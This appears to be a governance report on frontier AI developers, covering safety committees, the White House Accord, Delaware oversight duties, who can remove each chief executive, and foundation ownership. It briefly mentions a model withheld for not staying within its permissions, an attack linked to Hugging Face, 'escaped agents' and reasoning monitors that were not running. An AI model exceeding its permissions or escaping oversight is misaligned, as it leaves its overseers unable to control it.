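OpenAI's managers also publicly explained the next decision, announced on 28 September, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it had permission to do, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions that OpenAI had also temporarily halted the training of some of its most advanced models. Neither report mentions the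 committee, but it may still have been involved, since companies rarely publicise what a board committee does in private.

These were cautious decisions, and a company is better off when its managers stop a bad model themselves than when directors have to step in. But managers who pause work on their own authority can also restart it the same way. The committee matters most when it wants to stop something that Altman wants to continue, and apart from Kolter's two requests, there is little evidence of how such a dispute would end.

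In September, the Not For Private Gain campaign asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what it knew before the attack, and what staff and money it had. The campaign also asked OpenAI to publish the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. In November, OpenAI's spokesman cited safeguards and technical reports in reply to California's lawsuit, but these did not answer the campaign's questions about the committee.

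### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

KSL lists two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, as members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and the Trust, not the founders, appointed them both. Neither has made a career in AI, although Narasimhan runs a drug company and is used to having to prove that a product is safe before selling it.

Anthropic's committee has less say over releases than OpenAI's. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the committee "helps oversee" the safety and security of models. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and whether its plans are acceptable. Amodei therefore helps make the decision that an independent committee would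 be expected to check.

As an exception, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic's main reason for going ahead is that its systems add relatively little to the risks other companies' AI already poses. The trustees can therefore veto an argument that a company in a race will often find tempting. But the veto comes from a policy that the board rewrote in February 2026, and managers could also avoid it by relying on a different argument.

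Sharma suggests that boards ask whether a company has the money for a pause as well as the authority to order one. He recommends calculating the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, and deciding in advance what happens to managers who bypass a safeguard. Anthropic could probably afford a 90-day delay, so the main obstacle would be finding someone willing to order it. thezvi puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the offering and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Delaying one model would not wipe out a whole quarter's revenue, but even that loss would be about an eighth of the cash. Long delays would be harder to afford because Anthropic has also committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

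### Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft

Meta's board has a strongly protected privacy committee. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company to create an independent committee in 2019, when it also fined it $5 billion. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing one takes a supermajority. An outside assessor reports to them every quarter. A regulator can therefore put a fairly independent committee inside a company whose founder has most of the votes. The FTC's order does not extend these protections to the dangerous abilities of AI models.

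Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a board committee for risk and compliance, as part of a settlement with shareholders who accused its directors of failing to prevent antitrust violations. It also promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. A Microsoft board committee oversees the company's responsible AI policies along with environmental and social issues. These committees have much broader jobs than OpenAI's, so their members have to divide their time between particular models and other matters.

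A safety committee at SpaceX could hardly be independent of Musk, because he can replace most of the board at will and his votes also elect the other directors.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a single page of voluntary commitments.

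The companies promised four layers of checks. They would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring worked, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording for the fourth layer, an "independent committee of the board of directors". The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

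This would fill two of the gaps at OpenAI. The checks cover training as well as release, and the auditor's findings go to directors, so they would not have to rely entirely on executives' summaries. But the commitment does not expressly give the committee its own budget, the power to halt a model, or a duty to report its findings to anyone outside the company.

The Accord also leaves the companies free to choose a friendly auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's safety controls and then approve them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from strict qualification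 rules, but the problem she describes is real. Congress dealt with it in accounting by having a company's audit committee hire the auditor and barring auditors from selling many other services to the same client.

By December the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But they would only "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January to review the company's own compliance with the Accord.

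The Accord imposes no penalty on a company that misses these dates. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent audit might still face a suit for deceiving consumers, the kind of claim California has brought against OpenAI.

### The duty to monitor critical risks

Directors of Delaware companies have a legal reason to want a safety committee. Since the *Caremark* decision in 1996, shareholders have been able to sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company, or who had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Plaintiffs rarely win, because directors who tried to monitor the company but did it badly are normally not liable.

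*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made directors' duty of oversight more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had to recall all its products and nearly ran out of money. A shareholder used the board's records to argue that the directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it to them. Managers had received worrying test results that never reached the board.

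The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that only makes ice cream. Blue Bell had followed some food safety regulations, and managers sometimes spoke to the board about operations, but the court held that this was not a system for the board itself to monitor safety.

Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Crashes of its 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019 had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. The court found that the shareholders had described both kinds of failure, a missing system and an ignored warning. The directors settled before a trial could establish the facts, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million.

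By the same reasoning, model safety is probably mission critical for a company like Anthropic, whose business is almost entirely AI. Its board would be taking a legal risk if it had no regular way to hear about escaped agents. But both earlier cases concerned products under detailed safety regulation, and Delaware courts are more reluctant to hold directors liable when no law was broken. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. SolarWinds had assigned cybersecurity to board committees, but they had not reported on it to the full board for more than two years. The judge found that this was inadequate but did not amount to bad faith.

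Setting up a safety committee, even one that does little, can reduce directors' legal risk because the minutes of its meetings help show that the directors made an effort. But the minutes can also help plaintiffs if they record a warning that the directors then ignored, which gives committee members a reason to follow up on warnings.

Boeing's board set up its own Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after the second crash. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately.

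One accident does not show that the committee was useless, and nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented. But Boeing's workers made no record of removing the panel, so no report of it could have reached the directors. OpenAI had a similar gap in July 2026. The systems it uses to monitor its models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they could not have produced a warning for managers to pass on to Kolter's committee.

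## Who can remove the chief executive at each developer

A safety committee can block a model's release, but the chief executive still runs the company afterwards. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final internal decision on whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Directors who no longer trusted his judgment would have to replace him. This section describes who could now force out each developer's chief executive, by what vote, and who could reverse the decision.

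At most developers, the board can dismiss the chief executive. Delaware law gives the board this power unless the bylaws set another method, according to an article for founders on JD Supra. The developers differ mainly in who elects the board. SpaceX has also changed the vote required for a dismissal, and OpenAI seems to have done so too.

| Developer and its head | Who can dismiss the head | Who elects that body | Can the head block or replace it? | Date of source |
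|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | OpenAI Group's board, reportedly by two-thirds of its nonemployee directors | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Not alone, but he sits on both boards | May to Sept. 2026 |
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | The board | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three | Not alone; unclear whether founders and staff can override the Trust | Oct. and Nov. 2026 |
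| Google DeepMind (Koray Kavukcuoglu) and Alphabet (Sundar Pichai) | Pichai can dismiss Kavukcuoglu; Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have most votes | No | 2026 |
| Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | The board | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most votes | Yes, he can replace the directors | April and May 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI (Elon Musk) | Holders of most Class B votes | No election; Musk owns about 92% of Class B | Yes, with his own votes | June 2026 |
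| Microsoft (Satya Nadella) | The board | Shareholders, with one vote a share | No | 2025 |
| Mistral (Arthur Mensch) | Depends on its articles | Investors' agreement not public | Not public | None |
| DeepSeek (Liang Wenfeng) | Not public | Liang reportedly controls nearly all votes | Apparently yes; voting terms of the October round not public | June 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Mira Murati) | The board | Shareholders; founders' shares reportedly carry 100 votes each | Reportedly yes, since her vote outweighs all the others | 2025 |

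Microsoft has the most ordinary arrangement. Nadella chairs the board, according to its 2025 proxy statement, but he owns far too little stock to protect himself in an election. Pichai has no more protection, though in practice his directors would want to know what Page and Brin thought before removing him. Much less is known about the French developer Mistral. French law lets a company of its type decide in its articles how to dismiss its president, and investors often add private agreements.

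### OpenAI

To remove Altman, the Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors, which it can do "at any time" according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the new directors can then dismiss him. The Foundation could still choose the board even if it sold all its ordinary shares, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

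The company's directors could also dismiss the chief executive without waiting for the Foundation, but OpenAI made this harder in October 2025. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the new bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of the nonemployee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Drecksler was summarising an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness, who reportedly calculated that Altman needed only two other directors on his side to keep his job. That figure does not fit the rule. OpenAI Group then had seven voting directors, including Altman, so dismissing him would have taken four of the other six votes, and he would have needed three allies to prevent it. Two would be enough only if the rule required more than two-thirds, or if it counted Altman's own vote.

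Two more outside directors joined both boards in July 2026. If nobody has left since, OpenAI Group has eight nonemployee directors. Six of them would have to vote to remove Altman, so any three could block his removal.

The Foundation offers a way around those three. In September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined its board, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would observe the company's board without a vote, as Zico Kolter does. This seems to give OpenAI the second Foundation-only director it was due to have by late October, although the California Attorney General's memorandum had called for someone already on the board. The Foundation would then have eleven directors, and six would be enough to decide if it uses a simple majority, as the nonprofit's board did in 2023. Kolter, Christiano and four of the eight outside directors could therefore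 replace two of the four who supported Altman. If the two new directors agreed with those four outside directors, together they would have the six votes needed on the company's board.

This depends on the Foundation's current voting rules, which public accounts do not describe. It would also be a very hostile act among colleagues on the Foundation's board. Still, the two-thirds rule protects Altman less than it first appears to if directors who work only for the Foundation are willing to lead.

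Investors would have no legal way to reinstate Altman, because the Foundation would choose the replacement for any director they managed to remove. They also lacked that power in 2023, but Altman still returned after being removed that year.

In April 2026, weeks before his case went to trial, Musk said he would ask the court to remove Altman from his job. OpenAI objected that the late change raised many new issues (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). Musk's case failed on timing, so the judge never had to decide whether a donor could obtain such an order.

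### Anthropic

Anthropic's Trust was never meant to dismiss anyone itself. In 2023 a spokesperson said that it "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Trustees who wanted Amodei to go would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees agree among themselves. The founders have no known vote at this stage, though they helped to select the first trustees.
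2. The Trust fills its fourth seat on the board, if that is still empty. With only three directors, it could face a tie, and a tied motion fails.
3. The Trust asks its directors to act. If one refuses, it can remove that director and elect another. The founders' Class F share carries no vote on these seats.
4. The board meets and votes. The Trust's four directors can normally carry the motion even if the other three stay away.

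The fourth step is complicated because Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, chairs the board, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The Trust's directors might have to arrange a meeting about him without her help. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, would be the natural person to arrange it.

The founders could not reverse the vote with the Class F share, but they could make a successor's job harder. They could keep Amodei as a director after he lost his job, so the new chief executive would answer to a board that included both siblings. They could also vote down any merger that the successor needed.

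Anthropic's founders might have a stronger defence if they prepared it in advance. Delaware law allows bylaws that require more than a simple majority of directors to make a decision, and shareholders with most of the votes can normally add such a bylaw. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, four founders could use the Class F share to adopt a two-thirds rule. A decision by a board of seven would then need five votes, one more than the Trust can supply. If the charter allows founders and employees together to override the board, that would be an even stronger defence.

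A dismissal could also weaken the founders' control. Each "continuing founder" has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express. The phrase suggests but does not establish that Amodei might lose his vote along with his job. The remaining six could then deadlock, which would leave the decision to the Class A shareholders.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a main aim, but that she could still imagine Anthropic going through a crisis like OpenAI's. The extra steps make a rushed dismissal less likely, which helps when the evidence is weak, but they also give the chief executive more time to find out and organise a response.

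### Meta

Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg by an ordinary majority vote. He could then use his own votes to remove those who had opposed him and elect others, who would reappoint him. Delaware law lets shareholders act in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it, so he might need only a few hours. This is the usual pattern, in which "controllers rely on their power to replace the board", as Bebchuk put it in a comment quoted in LatestLY's *Can Elon Musk Be Fired From SpaceX?*

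In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised such issues for years, The Straits Times reported. The settlement gave Meta's directors an obvious occasion to discuss Zuckerberg's position, but he kept his job. The directors may well have wanted him to stay, but any who did not knew that he could undo a vote against him.

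The directors' formal power still has some value, because Zuckerberg would have to overrule the board in public and outside directors could explain why they had lost confidence in him. He could not stop them from resigning together, which would have much the same effect. Either step would help only if he cared about the embarrassment, or if lenders, staff or regulators reacted.

SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk without his own votes. Before the offering, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three officials who help oversee public pension money, complained in their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that public shareholders would carry most of the economic risk without a proportionate say in removing management.

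### Obstacles after the votes are counted

A founder dismissed by the board keeps the shares he already owns, so Amodei would still have his Anthropic stock and its votes. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but he is one of the largest investors in the fusion company Helion and asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for it, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. If such deals went ahead, OpenAI could dismiss him and still be doing business with companies he partly owned.

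Severance terms are easier to find at listed companies, which must disclose what their top executives would receive if dismissed. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab are private and do not have to, and Altman's terms, if he has any, are not public. Unvested pay also gives an executive a reason to stay in the job. Musk's SpaceX award pays out only if the company establishes a colony on Mars and reaches a value of $7.5 trillion, according to BeInCrypto's *$1.75 Trillion SpaceX IPO Hardwires Elon Musk As Single-Point Founder Risk*.

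Staff and suppliers can matter more than any of these terms, as they did when Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, connects that episode with "amoral drift", Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the slow loss of a company's social purpose under market pressure. Microsoft has since lost some of its leverage as a supplier, because OpenAI can now buy computing elsewhere. Replacing hundreds of researchers would be no easier now than it was then.

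A supplier or lender may also have leverage through its contract. A key-person clause, for example, lets it withdraw or renegotiate if a named executive leaves. Developers keep most of their large contracts at least partly secret, so outsiders can't tell how common these clauses are. Directors can find out which clauses their own company has agreed to, and they should ask for a list before they vote.

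They also need a successor who will accept the job and whom the staff will follow. Some OpenAI shareholders have privately suggested Bret Taylor, according to Mint. He has run a large public company, and Altman has already delegated many of his management duties. But Taylor chairs both boards that would be involved in dismissing Altman, so Altman's supporters could accuse Taylor of voting himself into the job. A voluntary handover may be more likely than a contested dismissal, because Taylor has publicly praised Altman's leadership and Altman said in December 2025 that he was "zero percent" excited about running a public company.

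BeInCrypto reports that SpaceX's prospectus warns investors that losing Musk could badly hurt the company, but names no successor. Google DeepMind's gradual handover from Demis Hassabis went more smoothly, but he was willing to go. A board can prepare similarly for an unwilling departure by giving a deputy real responsibility early and letting staff and suppliers get to know that person.

Routine preparation of this kind attracts little attention, but planning a particular dismissal is much harder to hide. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 did not tell the board's chair that they were meeting to do so. Fortune (2023) noted that this was unusual, because the chair normally decides when a board meets. OpenAI's chair is now an outside director. The chief executive chairs the board at Meta, SpaceX and Microsoft, and the chief executive's sister chairs it at Anthropic.

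Independent directors of American listed companies already have to meet regularly without management. They could discuss the chief executive's performance at every one of these meetings, so that if they wanted to consider replacing him, they would not have to call a special meeting that revealed it.

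## Foundations and steward-ownership trusts as owners of companies

Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large breweries, drug makers and engineering companies for generations. Their history is the longest record of what happens when the people who can replace a company's leaders have no financial stake in it.

### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation, which Danish law calls an enterprise foundation, has no owners and holds the controlling votes in a company. The founder usually sets it up near the end of his career and gives it his shares. In Denmark the gift is irrevocable, the foundation's board must govern independently of the founder, and nobody outside the foundation may hold property rights in it, according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024). The founder's children therefore cannot inherit the shares, and a bidder cannot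 take over the company unless the foundation agrees to sell.

A foundation's charter fixes its purpose. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, cite the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, as a typical example. The foundation must first secure the company's future on a sound business basis, and may give to charity only from what is left.

The founder picks the first board, which then normally elects its own new members. Board members receive a fixed fee and no share options, and nobody outside the board can remove them except the authorities. The Carlsberg Foundation is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board.

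Denmark has more than 1,300 registered enterprise foundations, but only about 100 large ones matter much to the economy (Thomsen, 2026, *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*). Companies owned by foundations make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market.

Some foundations hold most of a company's votes but a minority of its capital. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had 75.1% of the drug company's votes but only 24.9% of its shares in 2016, according to Medical Xpress (2016). It relies on shares with ten times the votes of those sold to the public, much as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The Carlsberg Foundation has about three-quarters of the brewery's votes and around 30% of its capital.

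At the German engineering company Bosch, the charitable Robert Bosch Foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes, while a partnership with almost no financial stake holds about 93% of the votes. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the optics company Carl Zeiss AG, so it doesn't need to separate capital from votes. Outside investors can buy shares only in a Zeiss subsidiary that makes medical equipment.

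### Supervision in Denmark and the United States

The Danish Business Authority supervises enterprise foundations. At least a third of a foundation's board must be independent of the founder and the founder's family, according to Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*. The foundation must also make reasonable payments towards its public purposes, publish annual reports, and disclose deals that involve a conflict of interest. The authority can demand information, investigate and, in serious cases, replace board members.

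However, the authority enforces only the law and the charter. It can't overrule a business decision or remove a board for managing the company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case serious enough for it to replace a board, involving a foundation created to evade creditors. The threat of removal may deter abuse, or the authority may be too passive. The small number of known scandals fits either explanation. The European Law Institute's *ELI European Enterprise Foundations Model Law* also provides for "legality supervision", so European lawyers seem to accept this limit.

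American law focuses more on preventing abuse by donors. A private foundation, meaning a charity that one or a few donors fund, faces a tax of up to 200% if it keeps more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Congress has made an exception for foundations that own a business outright, but a company that needs outside investors can't use it. Public charities, which normally have broader funding, are exempt from nearly all these restrictions. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so tax law allows it to control OpenAI but does little to protect the foundation from the company's investors.

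Most American purpose trusts, the legal form of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, have no public supervisor like Denmark's.

### Novo Nordisk in 2025

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. By the spring of 2025 its shares had lost more than half their value in under a year, and its rival Eli Lilly was overtaking it. On 16 May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, and gave the Novo Nordisk Foundation's wishes as one of the reasons. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company until 2016, joined the board as an observer. Maziar Mike Doustdar, who had led the company's international business, became chief executive in August.

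The foundation then sought to change the board. The board proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to a company statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting. The directors acknowledged that the foundation held most of the votes. Sørensen argued that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

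On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors. A fifth nominee, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn shortly before the vote. Four employee representatives and Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company, stayed on the board.

By then the foundation had 77% of the votes, so the result was certain, but some investors still objected. Norges Bank Investment Management, the manager of Norway's oil fund, abstained, and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the new directors, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025). Critics were particularly concerned that Sørensen would chair both the company and the foundation that controlled it. He promised to consider the interests of all shareholders and said he would stay for at most three years,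 according to Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk Brings Back Former CEO to Lead Board*. Shareholders re-elected him in March 2026.

Novo Nordisk's foundation had real as well as formal authority, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023. It helped that the foundation's candidate for chair had led the company for 16 years and that many investors shared its complaint about the company's results. A competitor also could not have taken over the business by hiring its staff, because the patents and factories would have stayed behind.

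This is weaker evidence that a foundation would restrain a very profitable company, because the Novo Nordisk Foundation stepped in when the business was doing badly, as an ordinary majority shareholder might have done. The intervention also removed a layer of protection, since most of the directors who left were independent of the foundation. Sørensen, the new chair, also led the foundation's board, which could dismiss him. Its other members could still outvote him, but nobody outside the foundation could make them do so.

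### Research on profits and survival

In Danish figures for 1982 to 2008, Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had about the same average return on equity as companies with other owners, and that their earnings fluctuated less. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to perform badly, because the people in charge gain little from higher profits and need not fear a takeover.

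They had three cautions about the comparison:

- Foreign companies often buy the most profitable ordinary Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and the sample. Foundations usually refuse to sell.
- A company short of capital may accept only its best projects, which raises its average return but not necessarily its total profit.
- Small foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their peers, and large ones better.

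Hansmann and Thomsen then compared 110 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another. They scored each foundation on features that should make its directors think like owners and judge the company objectively. Companies whose foundations scored higher tended to perform better. This may be because managers found these foundations' boards harder to capture. Hansmann and Thomsen found it more convincing that the board members identified more strongly with the founder's wishes, but their data could not settle the question.

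Some overlap between the foundation's board and the company's may help. Thomsen's later review links having foundation representatives on the company's board to higher profits, presumably because they give the foundation information it would otherwise lack. This doesn't justify putting nearly the same people on both boards, as OpenAI has done.

Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied 296 listed companies from many countries between 2001 and 2020, comparing 97 foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned companies earned higher returns on assets and had higher market values relative to assets. Unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, so outside shareholders may weaken the long-term focus that foundations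 are supposed to provide.

The two researchers do not claim that foundation ownership is inherently better, because founders who choose it may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Another reason for caution is that several industrial foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the researchers.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), a study of Danish companies that Thomsen cites, also found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, relied less on debt and changed their top managers less often. The lower turnover could mean that these companies choose managers well, or that their boards are reluctant to dismiss anyone.

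Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports Thomsen's claim that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. That probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership, because founders normally give foundations companies that have already survived for decades, whereas many ordinary companies fail young.

Hansmann and Thomsen doubted that this kind of selection could explain the profits. Half of the foundations in their sample had controlled their companies for more than fifty years, long enough for the founder's original success to have faded. This is a good argument, but foundations whose companies collapsed earlier would be missing from the sample.

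### Steward-ownership and Patagonia

Steward-ownership applies similar ideas to companies that may be much younger and smaller. People committed to the company's purpose, often its managers or employees, keep the votes and cannot sell control for private gain. Profits mainly support the business or its purpose, although investors can receive an agreed return.

A founder who holds all the votes could adopt steward-ownership rules and later cancel them. To prevent this, the Purpose Foundation, which promotes this model, takes a veto share in a company, typically with 1% of the votes and no right to profits. The company's stewards hold the other 99% and run it as they like, but they need the foundation's consent to sell the company or cancel the rules. The search engine Ecosia uses this arrangement.

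The veto is much narrower than the rights Chinese officials obtained at ByteDance. The holder of such a veto at an AI developer could block a sale to a larger company but could not dismiss the chief executive or stop a dangerous release.

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he had founded. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received 2% of the stock and all the votes. Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes, received the other 98%, which carries no votes. Eldar and Ørberg attribute the split to tax. Because Holdfast does not manage Patagonia, its income from the company counts as passive and is exempt from income tax.

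Patagonia's split also separates control from profits, as at Bosch, so the trustees have less reason to choose dividends over the company's environmental standards. But the Chouinards and their advisers still guide the trust, so the structure protects Patagonia's purpose more clearly against a future buyer than against the family's own mistakes.

### What carries over to AI developers

The successful European companies mostly face less conflict between profit and purpose than an AI developer with a safety mission. Eldar and Ørberg argue that Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex earn money for foundations to give away, so the foundations and outside investors both want profits. They contrast these "income-generating for-profits" with "socially oriented for-profits", where a nonprofit wants the business itself to serve a mission, even if it earns less. Investors then have a reason to resist, as they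 believe Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. The research on profitability comes largely from companies where this conflict is mild.

Eldar and Ørberg's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) places the restructured OpenAI in the first group and Anthropic in the second. OpenAI can present a military contract as a way to raise money for its Foundation's charitable work. Anthropic would find that argument harder to make because it has no charitable parent to fund.

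Eldar and Ørberg have a point about incentives, but their division is too sharp. OpenAI's directors must still consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, a duty that goes well beyond raising money for charity. Eldar and Ørberg also wrote in April 2026, before Anthropic's founders received a majority of the general shareholder vote and became a powerful rival to the Trust.

Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* contrast OpenAI with Novo Nordisk, whose Danish foundation, they say, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. Sørensen chairs both the foundation and the company, which weakens that contrast, but OpenAI's two boards overlap far more.

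Frontier developers also need far more outside capital than most foundation-owned companies. Thomsen considers limited access to new equity the main weakness of foundation ownership, because foundations don't want to dilute their control. Studies have found slower sales growth at foundation-owned companies, including those in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A brewery can accept slower growth more easily than an AI developer, which must keep buying computing power to stay near the frontier.

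Unequal voting rights solve part of this problem. Novo Nordisk's foundation kept control with about a quarter of the shares, and the OpenAI Foundation received a similar stake. But a developer with this structure still depends on its investors, so Eldar and Ørberg want nonprofit boards, above all, to be independent of those investors. They concede that board independence was not enough at OpenAI in 2023. They also want public authorities to monitor whether such companies pursue their missions, though they admit that responsible AI is hard to define precisely.

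Another difficulty is that foundations act slowly compared with AI developers. Novo Nordisk's foundation took six months after a change of chief executive to put a new board in place, which is fast for a foundation that plans decades ahead. An AI developer could train and release several models in that time.

European foundations also seldom have to confront a founder. Most founders of Danish foundations gave up their shares at the end of their careers and are now dead, and their foundations exist partly to carry out their wishes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, founders still run the companies and have helped choose the people who oversee them.

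A supervisor like Denmark's could help outsiders monitor a board that chooses its own members. Its disclosure rules would expose conflicts of interest, and regular reports would have revealed more than Anthropic did while it kept its trust agreement private. The supervisor would normally treat a model's release as a business decision and leave it to the company. But if a foundation's charter made safety its purpose and the board openly ignored that purpose, the supervisor could treat this as a breach and replace board members.

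A scientific academy appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's board members, so they cannot simply fill vacancies with their friends. An academy could also find people able to judge technical evidence about AI, an area where Anthropic's current trustees are weak. However, it would have to guard its own independence, since AI companies employ or fund many of the scientists best qualified to serve.

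## Personal accountability rules for senior executives

Denmark's supervisor oversees the boards of foundations but leaves the choice of a company's chief executive to its directors. In Britain, a bank cannot appoint a permanent chief executive without approval from financial regulators, who can later fine that person or ban them from senior jobs in finance.

### The British rules for bankers

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most other British financial firms. Mondaq's *UK SMCR Reform* (2025) traces it to the 2008 financial crisis and to *Changing Banking for Good*, a 2013 report by a parliamentary commission. The commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. HBOS, one of Britain's largest lenders, had needed a rescue in 2008, yet the regulator punished only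 one of its executives.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Before someone takes one of the most senior jobs, the regulator must be satisfied that the person is "fit and proper", which means honest, competent and financially sound. The candidate also needs a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business he or she will answer for.

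If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that part of the business. It must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. A 2013 law would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, but the government abandoned this requirement before it took effect. Managers must also follow conduct rules of their own, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators. Penalties include public censure, unlimited fines, suspensions and bans.

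The PRA applied the reasonable-steps test to a technology executive in 2023, when it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not get into their accounts. Abarca had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking that claim well enough.

### The case against Jes Staley

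Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2018 the two regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague, but he kept his job. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* found that the fine was the only enforcement action in the regime's first seven years.

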